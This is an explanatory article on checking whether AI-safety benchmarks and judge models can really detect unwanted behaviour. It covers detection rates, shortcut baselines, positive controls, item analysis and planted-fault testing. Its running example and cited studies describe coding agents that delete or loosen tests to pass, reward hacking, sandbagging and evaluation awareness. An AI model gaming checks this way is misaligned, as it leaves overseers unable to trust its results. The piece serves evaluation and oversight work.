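# How to test whether a benchmark can catch the behaviour it targets

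## What a detection rate measures and what can inflate it

A benchmark for unwanted AI behaviour is a fixed set of test cases that researchers use to find out whether an AI system misbehaves, or whether a monitoring tool notices when it does. The behaviours range from toxic language to cheating on assigned work. Most of these benchmarks produce a percentage score, and a score at or near the maximum is hard to interpret because it can result from either a good system or a weak benchmark.

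Suppose a company uses coding agents, which are language models that write and run software on their own, to fix bugs in its products. An agent's work counts as done when the program's tests pass, so it can also succeed by tampering with the tests, such as by deleting a failing test or rewriting one to accept a wrong answer. The company has a second language model, the judge, read the record of each run and flag tampering. To test the judge, engineers collect 80 recorded runs, 40 in which the agent tampered and 40 in which it worked honestly. The judge flags all 40 tampered runs, a detection rate of 100%, and 1 of the honest runs.

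The 80 runs are the corpus, and each run is a case. A tampered run is a positive case because it contains the targeted behaviour, and an honest run is a clean case. The detector is whatever decides whether a case shows the behaviour. Here it is the judge, but it could also be a trained classifier, a fixed rule or a human reviewer. The scorer is the part of the benchmark that turns a run into a pass or a fail, here a short script that compares the judge's verdict with the engineers' label.

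| | Tampered runs (positive cases) | Honest runs (clean cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the run | 40 true positives | 1 false positive |
| Judge does not flag the run | 0 false negatives | 39 true negatives |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

The true-positive rate is the share of positive cases that the detector flags, here 40/40 or 100%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags, here 1/40 or 2.5%. Machine-learning researchers usually call the true-positive rate recall, and medical researchers call it sensitivity. According to Feinstein's *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, the biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy introduced the term sensitivity in 1947. He paired it with specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate.

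A true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate. R-Judge, for example, tests whether models can tell safe records of agent behaviour from unsafe ones. Of its 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of such benchmarks, calculates the score of a program that always answers "unsafe". Its recall is 1.0 and its specificity is 0. The benchmark's headline metric, F1, combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. For this program, precision equals the share π of records that are unsafe, so F1 = 2π/(1+π) = 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models in the comparison. The judge in the example cannot be getting its detection rate this way, because it flagged only one of 40 honest runs.

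Many detectors give a grade, and any grade above a chosen cut-off counts as a flag. With a lower cut-off, a detector catches more tampering but also flags more honest agents. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) graded coding runs from 0 to 10 for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, and chose cut-offs to target a 5% false-positive rate. On 1,577 cases, four language-model judges caught between 67% and 87% of the reward hacking, with false-positive rates between 3.5% and 11.1%. A perfect 40 of 40 is surprisingly good compared with those results, which is a reason to examine the forty cases.

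### Detector benchmarks and behaviour benchmarks

The company's test is a detector benchmark, a set of labelled cases that shows whether a detector flags the bad ones. A behaviour benchmark gives a model prompts or tasks and counts how often the model itself misbehaves. *BAITBENCH* (2026) is a behaviour benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and records how often agents exploit them to raise their score. The rate across all agents was 57.1%. Two language-model judges decided which runs counted as exploits, so a benchmark of this kind uses a detector as part of its scoring.

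Sensitivity means different things in detector benchmarks and behaviour benchmarks. In a detector benchmark, it is the share of labelled positives that the detector flagged, which readers can get directly from the results table. In a behaviour benchmark, it is the chance that the benchmark catches a model that has the behaviour. Readers can't work this out from the pass rate, because nobody knows beforehand which models have the behaviour. The benchmark catches such a model only if the task draws out the behaviour and the scorer detects it.

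Suppose an agent tampers in 2% of tasks and the scorer catches half of the tampering. Each task then has a 1% chance of ending in a recorded failure. Over 40 tasks, the chance of recording at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, so the agent will pass all 40 tasks about two times in three.

In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on pass rates, the share of cases with a given binary outcome. They object that people present these rates as measures of general safety when they measure resistance to specific prompts.

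The scorer's share of the problem has an exact form. Let *b* be the true share of runs that contain the behaviour and *f* the share that the scorer fails. On average,

*f* = *b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the scorer's own true-positive and false-positive rates. Anyone who knows both rates can solve for the true share: *b* = (*f* − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. (They treat a correct answer as the positive case, so their sensitivity and specificity trade places with the ones here.) They also point to the extreme case of a judge that accepts everything. Both its rates are zero, every model gets a perfect score, and the correction has nothing to work with. To estimate the two rates, Lee and colleagues use a set of cases that people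 have labelled. In practice, then, a behaviour benchmark with a language model as its scorer needs a detector benchmark for that scorer.

*BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task description, the record of the agent's steps and the outcome, and asked it whether the agent had hacked the reward. The model missed 65% of the real exploits and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. If it scored a behaviour benchmark with these error rates, an agent that never cheats would look worse than one that always does, because the model would flag 62.5% of the honest agent's runs and only 35% of the cheating agent's.

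### Where a ceiling comes from

A benchmark has reached its ceiling when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate better systems from worse ones. This is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a study that found high or very high saturation, meaning that the top systems' scores had bunched together, in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. In a benchmark for unwanted behaviour, a ceiling can have four causes.

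A judge may have a high detection rate because it recognises tampering in whatever form it comes. No single check establishes this directly, but the case for it grows stronger as other explanations are ruled out. The strongest evidence is that the judge detects disguised cases at the same rate. These contain the same behaviour without the wording or form that gives it away.

The cases may also be too obvious. If every tampering agent deleted a test file and no honest agent opened the test folder, the judge could score 40 out of 40 by looking for deleted files. Such a feature is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label without the judge having to recognise the behaviour. Engineers can check whether a crude rule gets the same score, and they can write disguised cases. They can also repeat the test with a held-out model, one that took no part in writing, filtering or tuning the corpus,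 in case the cases only suit the model that helped make them. A behaviour benchmark can be obvious in a slightly different way. Its task may look so much like a test, or offer so little reward for cheating, that even a model with the behaviour doesn't show it.

A lenient or broken scorer can give the same result. Suppose the engineers began with 50 tampered runs, but their script silently dropped ten because it could not parse the judge's reply. The reported detection rate would then be 40 of 40. The audit of R-Judge had to leave out one model because 21% of its output was unparseable. Scorers that run code have gaps too. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking by programming agents, found that held-out tests, which the agent never sees, were not a foolproof way to catch cheating. Some agents also cheated and still failed the visible tests, so a study that looks only at fully correct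 answers would miss them. Engineers can check the scorer by planting known faults in otherwise correct runs to see whether the scorer detects them, as programmers do with software in mutation testing. Or they can run a known-positive model, one that somebody has trained or instructed to misbehave, through the whole benchmark.

Lastly, the system may have seen the test cases before. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises the possibility that models have trained on public benchmark data and recognise the questions. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) cites a demonstration in which training a model on a test set produced nearly perfect accuracy. The remedy is to use new or private cases that the model cannot have seen.

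Obvious cases also tend to be familiar ones, so the two are hard to tell apart. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely than hard ones to appear word for word in training data, because hard items are written by specialists and circulate less widely. An engineer who replaces an old easy corpus with a new hard one therefore changes both difficulty and familiarity, and either change could explain a lower score.

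### The positive control

When a model records no failures on a behaviour benchmark, the result is like a negative medical test. Laboratories test patients' samples alongside a positive control, a sample known to contain the target. A positive result on the control shows that the procedure can detect the target, which makes a patient's negative result informative. If the control comes up negative, the laboratory can't interpret the patients' negative results, because a procedure that didn't work would have produced them too.

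The CDC (2023), the US public health agency, applies the rule strictly in its instructions for its COVID-19 PCR test. Every run must include a positive control of laboratory-made viral RNA and a tube of water that must test negative. If either gives the wrong result, the laboratory discards the run and repeats it. The laboratory also checks each patient's sample for a human gene, which shows that the swab picked up human material. If a sample shows neither the virus nor the human gene, the laboratory must report it as invalid, not negative.

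These controls all have counterparts in a benchmark. A known-positive model replaces the viral RNA, clean cases replace the water, and evidence that the agent engaged with the task replaces the human gene. In BAITBENCH, a Kimi model had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 20.8% of all runs, but its rate was 46.8% among the runs that the benchmark counts as engaged. Much of the difference came from runs not counted as engaged, which are little evidence of whether the model avoids reward hacking.

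In a detector benchmark the positive cases are the controls, and the company's judge detected all 40. But a strong control shows only that the test works, not how faint a signal it can detect. The CDC lists its own control as a guard against "substantial reagent failure", and warns elsewhere in the instructions that a sample with too few organisms can still give a false negative.

### The spectrum effect

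In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein asked why so many medical tests had proved worthless after promising early results. They found two recurring faults in the studies. Some researchers had tried the test on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, which gave it "falsely high values". Others had not interpreted the test independently of the true diagnosis.

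One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a substance measured in the blood. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett report in *How to Use an Article About a Diagnostic Test* that CEA was raised in 35 of 36 people with known advanced cancer of the colon or rectum, a sensitivity of 97%, and that levels were much lower in healthy people. When later studies included patients with earlier cancers and patients with diseases that doctors might mistake for colorectal cancer, accuracy fell sharply, and doctors stopped using CEA for diagnosis and screening. A recent pooled analysis in *Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers* found a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 86% for colorectal cancer. A detection rate of 40 of 40 could be inflated in the same way.

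Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain how the choice of patients can inflate a test's measured accuracy. Many diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present, and every test measures this range with some error. Small errors are most likely to change the result for people near the cut-off. A study of obvious cases includes few such people, so the test looks excellent. In their hypothetical example, researchers try a test for bacterial infection on 40 infected patients from a hospital clinic and 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, and find a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. In the general population, the test's sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. If a tenth of a doctor's patients are infected, a positive result is 78% likely to be right based on the study's figures, but 50% likely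 based on those for the general population.

Tampering also varies in how blatant it is. An agent might delete the test file, or it might loosen a numerical tolerance just enough for a wrong answer to pass. Suppose a judge catches all of the blatant tampering and half of the subtle kind. If *w* is the share of blatant cases among the positives, its true-positive rate is *w* + 0.5(1 − *w*). The same judge therefore scores 100% on a corpus of blatant cases, 75% on an even mix, and 55% when one case in ten is blatant. Because the rate depends on the mix, a benchmark should report both. Adding more cases of the same kind narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove this dependence. The false-positive rate depends on the mix of negatives as well, since an agent that never opened the test folder is easier to clear than one that rewrote an outdated test because the user asked for it.

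A corpus can become narrow by accident. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* describes how studies of tuberculosis tests often enrol people who come to clinics with symptoms. These people tend to have more of the bacteria that the tests detect, so sensitivity may fall substantially when health workers screen people who feel well. Engineers select cases in the same way when they build a corpus from tampering that somebody happened to notice. Labelling can narrow the corpus further. According to the tuberculosis article, a restrictive reference standard can raise the measured sensitivity if it correlates with the test under study. If the company's engineers counted a run as tampered only when another language model agreed, they would remove the runs that language models tend to miss, and a judge built on a similar model could then catch all the tampered runs that remain.

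## Checking whether a shortcut can earn the score

The easiest checks use a benchmark's existing cases. Before writing any new runs, the company's engineers can test whether a program that doesn't look for tampering would also catch 40 of 40.

### Baselines that cannot recognise the behaviour

The simplest baseline is the program from the R-Judge example, which flags every case. Its F1 is 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of positive cases. This was 0.690 on R-Judge and would be 0.947 on a corpus with 90% positive cases.

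The five real models with F1 scores below 0.690 on R-Judge scored from 0.30 to 0.57, although *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Another model, o3-mini, cleared 97% of the safe records, more than any other model in the comparison, but its F1 was only 0.702. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive rate and the specificity, is harder to raise with a shortcut. It is 0.5 for the program that flags everything, 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B (which cleared just 4% of the safe records), 0.76 for o3-mini, and 0.99 for the company's judge.

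A trivial policy can also score well on a behaviour benchmark. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a benchmark of harmful requests, and an agent that does nothing never tampers with a test. AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, counts a failed attempt as safe. The remedy is to score the same model on harmless tasks as well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that models which did well on two benchmarks of harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. The harmful-request benchmarks therefore partly measure a general readiness to refuse.

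A bag-of-words classifier is a more demanding baseline. It counts how often each word occurs in a text, ignores the order, and learns from labelled cases how much weight to give each word. It can't follow what an agent did, so if it separates tampered runs from honest ones, vocabulary alone is enough to earn the score.

Such a classifier gives each case a number, and researchers usually report how well the numbers rank the cases, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC in some papers). The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher number than a randomly chosen clean case, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has 0.5. The company's 40 tampered and 40 honest runs make 1,600 pairs, so with no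 ties, an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that 1,440 pairs are in the right order.

Counting words is almost enough to do well on some safety tasks. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier that counted single words and pairs of words could rely on slurs and stock attack phrases to detect toxic language and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Its AUROC was 0.90 to 0.98. Word counts were less effective at judging whether a text's tone was positive or negative, reaching 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that used a language model's internal activity.

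The word counter's score also depends on the amount of labelled data. On toxicity, its AUROC was 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples and 0.836 with 500. The company has 80, so a word counter that does badly on those may have had too little to learn from.

### What DynaBench's two results mean

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tried a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, on seven public benchmarks of compliance with written rules. In one of them, DynaBench, each of the 543 test transcripts comes with a policy, and about half of the transcripts break it. A detector should compare the transcript with the policy, but the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.982 and an F1 of 0.88 without being given the policy.

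Sadhu and colleagues got these scores by cross-validation within the test set. They split the 543 transcripts into five parts, trained the classifier on four and scored it on the fifth, then rotated the parts, so the classifier always learned from other test cases. When they trained it on DynaBench's separate training set instead, its F1 on the same test cases was between 0.51 and 0.61, which they describe as near chance. A program that flagged every transcript would get 0.66 by the formula above.

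The AUROC of 0.982 means that vocabulary predicts the labels within the test set, so a high score there doesn't show that a detector has applied the policy. The low F1 means that the same link between words and labels can't be learned from the training set. A detector trained only on that set probably didn't learn the shortcut from it, and word counting scores well below the detectors tested under the official split. The least trustworthy scores are from detectors tuned on the test cases or on cases from the same source. The company should cross-validate a word counter within its 80 runs, then train another on runs from a different project and test it on the 80. If only the first predicts the labels well, the vocabulary cue is specific to the company's runs.

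Other benchmarks had the same problem as DynaBench. Sadhu and colleagues judged that four of the seven could not show whether a detector works, because a text-only baseline scored high on them and their own detector did not clearly beat it.

| Benchmark | Where the labels come from | AUROC of the word-count baseline | Verdict of Sadhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | A verdict narrated in the text | 0.982 | Unfit |
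| AIReg-Bench | Human experts | 0.957 | Unfit |
| SafePyramid | The rule text | Above 0.90 | Unfit |
| OmniCompliance | Records of enforcement | 0.896 | Unfit |
| CompliBench | A narrated verdict and metadata | 0.879 | Borderline |
| FlexBench | Moderation labels | 0.802 | Sound |
| IFEval | A mechanical check | 0.574 | Sound |

The AIReg-Bench result shows why expert labels aren't enough reason to trust a corpus, because the labels may be right while the documents are still easy to sort by style. Sadhu and colleagues attribute this to writers deciding the outcome before they write the text, which leaves traces of the outcome in their wording.

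The engineers should measure the chance level they compare against, because trying many versions of a detector and keeping the best raises its score by luck. Sadhu and colleagues put random settings of their detector through the usual selection procedure, and these averaged an AUROC of 0.71 on OmniCompliance. The company can do something similar by shuffling the labels of its runs and repeating the whole analysis.

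### Reading only part of the input

Some judgements need two pieces of information. For example, whether an agent that rewrote a test was tampering depends on what it did and what the user had asked for. If a classifier can predict the label from either piece alone, a model can score well on the corpus without making the judgement.

SafePyramid fails in this way. Each of its cases pairs a conversation with a rule, and the label depends on both. Yet a word-counting classifier that read only the rule got an AUROC above 0.90 at every level of difficulty, so the rule alone was usually enough to predict the label. The same kind of classifier got exactly 0.500, or chance level, when it read only the conversation. The equivalent test for the company's corpus would use a classifier that sees only the user's request. If it can pick out the tampered runs, the engineers probably drew tampered and honest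 runs from different kinds of task. Multiple-choice benchmarks have a similar weakness, since models can often find the right option without seeing the question.

Engineers can also withhold part of the input from the detector itself. Sadhu and colleagues built a detector that reads a language model's internal activations. Given both a rule and a scenario, it reached an AUROC of 0.952 on OmniCompliance. It reached 0.955 both without the rule and with a rule from an unrelated field of law or policy, so its score did not depend on the rule. When they kept the rule and removed the scenario, the AUROC fell to 0.563, which shows that removing input could lower the score.

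They then built 200 sets of cases in which neither the rule nor the scenario alone could give the answer. In one set, a rule lets a bank apply lighter checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000, and a second rule swaps the two limits. One scenario describes a retail account holding $2,500, and the other an institutional account holding the same amount. Each rule and each scenario appears once with a violation and once without, so word counting scores 0.500 by design. The activation detector scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and two widely used safety classifiers scored between 0.50 and 0.52. A language-model judge scored 0.507 when it had to answer at once, but 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets when it could reason step by step. The cases were therefore solvable, and the detectors' earlier scores were little evidence of whether they could solve them.

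### Removing the suspected cue

A baseline can show that a shortcut exists, but not whether the judge uses it. The engineers can test this by deleting the suspected cue from every run and scoring the judge again.

Any deletion might confuse the judge, however, so they also need a control copy of the corpus, in which they delete a random span of the same length from each run. Suppose agents that tampered often wrote "just make it pass" in their notes. If the judge flags 14 of the 40 tampered runs with that phrase deleted, but 39 with a random span deleted, it relied mostly on the phrase. Several random deletions are better than one, because a single span might happen to contain something important.

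| Effect of removing the cue | Effect of removing a random span | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop | Little change | The detector relied on the cue |
| Large drop | Large drop | Deletion itself harms the detector |
| Little change | Little change | The detector didn't need this cue, though it may use others |

One researcher applied this check to a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. The probe was meant to detect whether the model believed it was being monitored, and it had an AUROC of 1.00. Removing one tag from the prompt lowered the AUROC to 0.50, while removing a random span of the same length barely changed it. The researcher concluded that the probe had been tracking the tag rather than the model's belief.

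The drop is clear, but that conclusion goes slightly too far, because the tag was also how the model could tell whether it was being monitored. Without it, even a probe that read the model's belief would have had nothing to detect and would have fallen to chance. The experiment does show that these prompts could not separate the two explanations. The company could make the same mistake. If the engineers delete the command that removed a test file, they delete the tampering along with the cue, and the judge would be right to stop flagging the run. They should remove only text whose removal would not change the correct label.

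*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* describes a related problem.

The 2026 study examined probes that seem to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only model studied, the probes responded to prompt format. Benchmark questions tend to share a layout that everyday requests lack, so a probe can score well by detecting that layout.

If removing a suspected leak barely lowers the score, a detector may still be using a shortcut. Cases in OmniCompliance originally came with a field that stated the outcome, such as a fine for privacy violations. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the field and refitted their detector, its AUROC fell only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the rest of the text carried the same information.

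When engineers don't know which cue to suspect, they can measure several simple features and see which ones predict the label. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, did this for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions whose current version pairs each of 790 questions with a true answer and a false one. They measured six surface features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long those words are on average and how varied they are. A simple classifier given only these six numbers, without the question, labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715.

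Namjoo and colleagues then dropped one feature at a time. Leaving out the number of negations lowered the AUROC to 0.641, and leaving out both negation features lowered it to 0.592. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. They point out that this difference is partly legitimate, because the right reply to a misconception is often "no".

Results of the same audit on thirteen other benchmarks ranged from almost no leak (0.509 on PIQA) to an almost complete one. On HaluEval QA, which tests whether a detector can spot made-up answers, the six features reached 0.973. The made-up answers averaged 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the accurate ones. A later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test cases from HaluEval QA and inherited the flaw. Anyone who borrows test cases should rerun the audit on them.

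Namjoo and colleagues also repaired TruthfulQA by removing the pairs that contributed most to the pattern. On the remaining 476 pairs, the AUROC was 0.528. The ranking of 14 models on this smaller set stayed close to the original, with a rank correlation of 0.915, so the leak probably didn't determine which models scored highest.

If the engineers find a shortcut, they may have to make a narrower claim. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes rules for probes that look for malicious instructions hidden in what a computer-using agent sees. Researchers should report how well metadata alone, such as prompt length, separates the cases. If metadata separates them almost perfectly, researchers may say that the probe distinguishes clean cases from this kind of attack in this data, but not that it detects malicious content. By the same standard, the company could say that its judge separates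 these 40 tampered runs from these 40 honest ones.

### Looking at the items

The checks so far treat the corpus as a whole. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, looks at each question separately. In its two-parameter model, the chance that a test-taker passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here θ is the test-taker's level of the trait that the exam measures, and *b* is the item's difficulty, the trait level at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply that chance rises near *b*. In a behaviour benchmark the test-takers are models and passing means behaving well, while in the company's detector benchmark the test-takers are judges and passing means catching a tampered run.

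The information that one answer gives about θ is *a*²P(1 − P). It is largest when P is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as P approaches 1, because an answer that everyone could have predicted tells nobody anything. With *a* = 1, the figures are:

| Chance of passing | Information from one item | Items needed to match one 50% item |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | About 3 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | About 25 |
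| 99.9% | 0.001 | About 250 |

The standard error of θ is roughly one over the square root of the total information. It is 0.32 for forty items that a judge has a 50% chance of passing, and 1.6 for forty items with a 99% chance. By convention the test-takers' levels have a standard deviation of 1, so the forty easy items leave more uncertainty about one judge's level than there is variation among judges.

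Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted this model to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and up to 192 language models. They dropped items that had no usable answers or on which all the models got the same result, which left 5,067. Few items were completely uninformative, then, at least across models that ranged from one billion to about a trillion parameters. Many still added little. A procedure that chose each item according to the model's previous answers could estimate the full score on several benchmarks from about ten items, a saving of 97 to 99%. On three of them its error was 18 to 34% lower than that of ten random items. (They also used the response patterns to look for sandbagging, where a model behaves differently because it is under test.)

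The advantage of choosing items carefully faded with longer tests. At 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found savings of about a hundredfold on benchmarks whose items varied widely in discrimination, and smaller savings where items were more uniform. Neither result shows that either the short or the long test measures safety in real use. If the full benchmark's score is misleading, a ten-item test that reproduces it will be misleading too.

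The company has too few judges to fit such a model. Even with well over a hundred models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got unstable estimates until they added statistical constraints. But the engineers can run half a dozen judges of varying quality, including some small, cheap ones, and count how many catch each tampered run. If the weakest judge also catches all 40, the runs are easy to catch.

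An item that every model passes may still be worth keeping. Low information means that it doesn't separate the models tested so far, which may all be well behaved. A model with the unwanted behaviour might fail it. However, perfect scores can also come from the choice of prompt. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports that 11 of 22 models refused every harmful request placed inside one well-known jailbreak, but none of the same models had a perfect score when the results were averaged over three jailbreaks.

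### Saturation

Item analysis has a counterpart for whole benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, which found that 29 of 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level anyone has observed. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that level, the benchmark has stagnated, perhaps because it is noisy or because current models share a weakness.

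The study measures this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. If the result is R, the saturation index is e^(−R²), which is 1 when the scores are identical. Values of 0.7 or more count as high. If the company tries five judges, and the best catches all 40 tampered runs while the fifth-best catches 39, the index is 0.85.

This number depends heavily on how the study calculates the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, it treats each test set as if it had only the square root of its actual number of items. Counting all 40 runs would make the company's index 0.36, which is only moderate. When the study made the same change across its 60 benchmarks, their ranking stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The figure of 29 in 60 is therefore less reliable than the evidence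 that some benchmarks are more saturated than others.

Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, but part of this correlation follows from the index itself, which uses test set size. Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The paper also stresses that saturation is not a flaw in itself. If a benchmark is valid, scores bunch at the top because the models have mastered the task. The index can't distinguish this mastery from high scores on a test set of obvious cases.

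### When no shortcut turns up

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed why a clean result from these checks is weak evidence. A corpus is open to cheating if a classifier succeeds with part of the input, but even when the classifier fails, a shortcut may still lie in the combination of the parts. They built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that no classifier could detect from one part alone. They also found such patterns in SNLI, a real benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers had set aside some of its examples as "hard" because a classifier given only the second sentence got them wrong. That classifier solved 15% of them once it was also given a few trivial patterns from the first sentence.

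The company's corpus could contain such a shortcut. Suppose the user's request named the edited test file in every honest run where the agent edited a test, but never in the tampered runs. The two groups might look alike to someone who compared only the requests or only the agents' actions. A rule that checked whether the request named the edited file would still separate them perfectly, without checking whether any edit was legitimate. It would miss an agent that had permission to update a test and used it to make a wrong answer pass. A word counter would be unlikely to find this pattern, and nobody would think to remove it. Engineers who find no shortcut have therefore ruled out only the ones they tried, though finding one would show that the corpus is weak.

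## Planting known faults to test the scorer

The company's 40 tampered runs are the ones somebody noticed. Nobody knows how many others there were, so even a corpus without shortcuts can't show what share of all tampering the judge would catch. The engineers can avoid part of this problem by planting faults themselves. If they edit an honest run so that the agent tampers with a test, they know what is wrong and at which step, without anyone having to spot it. Programmers have checked their own tests this way since the 1970s.

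### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether a program's tests would detect a bug. A tool makes one small change to a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than", and runs the tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. If a test that passed on the original now fails, the tests have detected the mutant. The tool repeats this with many other single changes, and the mutation score is the percentage of mutants that the tests detect.

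In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) explained that tiny errors might be informative because tests that uncover simple errors are often good at uncovering much more complex ones. They called this the coupling effect. Cummings (2019), in *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing*, describes how they used it. When a mutant, a copy of the program with a small planted error, passes all the tests, the programmer adds a test that tells it apart from the original, and continues until no mutant passes them all.

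Some mutants never fail a test, because the change makes no difference. *Lecture 2*, a set of university lecture notes, gives an example with a program that finds the smaller of two numbers by returning *a* if *a* < *b* and *b* otherwise.

| Version of the program | Result when *a* = 1, *b* = 2 | Result when *a* = 2, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Mutant with *a* > *b* | 2 | 2 |
| Mutant that always returns *b* | 2 | 1 |
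| Mutant with *a* ≤ *b* | 1 | 1 |

A test with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 detects one of the three mutants, and a test with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 detects two. No test can detect the mutant with *a* ≤ *b*, because it differs from the original only when the two numbers are equal, when returning either one gives the same result. Programmers call this an equivalent mutant. The second test scores 67% if they count it and 100% if they leave it out. A mutation score therefore depends on how carefully someone has separated equivalent mutants from errors that the tests missed.

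The company would face the same problem if an engineer edited a run so that the agent deleted a test file that the test program never loaded. The judge may be right not to flag that deletion. Before counting a planted fault as a positive case, the engineers should confirm that it matters, for example by checking that a wrong answer that failed the original test now passes.

### Planting a fault in an agent's run

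To adapt mutation testing to a detector benchmark, the engineers plant faults in records of agents' work:

1. They choose a run that they have confirmed to be honest. This is the clean parent.
2. They change one of the agent's actions. For example, an agent that corrected the program now loosens the test instead.
3. They replay the edited list of actions in a fresh copy of the environment, so that every later output is what the computer would really have produced. Outputs written by hand might contradict each other and give the fault away.
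4. They record the type of fault, the step where it occurs, whether the final result is still correct, and whether the change is visible in the part of the record that the judge reads.
5. They give the judge both the faulty run and its clean parent, mixed in with the other runs.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, applied this method to a simulated customer-support desk. For each refund request, a scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks whether the customer is eligible, issues the refund or escalates the case, and then replies. The payment tool, like a real one, pays out even if the agent has skipped the eligibility check, so the agent can complete a refund that breaks the rules. The test set had 400 runs, with 100 clean runs and 50 for each of six types of fault.

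Mohammadi tested the main judge, a language model with 14 billion parameters, in two set-ups. In one, it read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. In the other, it read every step and was told to check each one.

| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Flagged by the reply-only judge | Flagged by the step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
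| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before finishing the task | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (clean runs) | | 33% | 0% |

### Paired discrimination

In four of the six fault types, the final reply was identical to the clean parent's, so the reply-only judge could not detect the fault. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, but it flagged the clean parents equally often, so these percentages don't measure detection. The higher rate for wrongful refunds than for wrong lookups, for example, does not mean the judge is better at spotting wrongful refunds.

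The judge tended to flag runs that involved a refund, whether or not they contained a fault. Among the clean runs, it flagged 23 of the 34 in which the agent issued a refund, 10 of the 16 in which the customer had already received one, and none of the other 50. An agent can refund the wrong amount only when a refund is due, so those faults all fell in scenarios where the judge raised many false alarms. Wrong lookups could occur in any scenario, including those without refunds, so the judge flagged a smaller share of them.

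Mohammadi addresses this by reporting paired discrimination, the share of faults that a judge flags minus the share of their clean parents that it flags. If the company plants 40 faults and the judge flags 36 of them and 12 of their clean parents, the judge's true-positive rate is 90%, but its paired discrimination is (36 − 12)/40 = 0.60. A judge that flags every fault and no parents scores 1, and one that flags faults and parents equally often scores 0, as the reply-only judge did on all four types of hidden fault.

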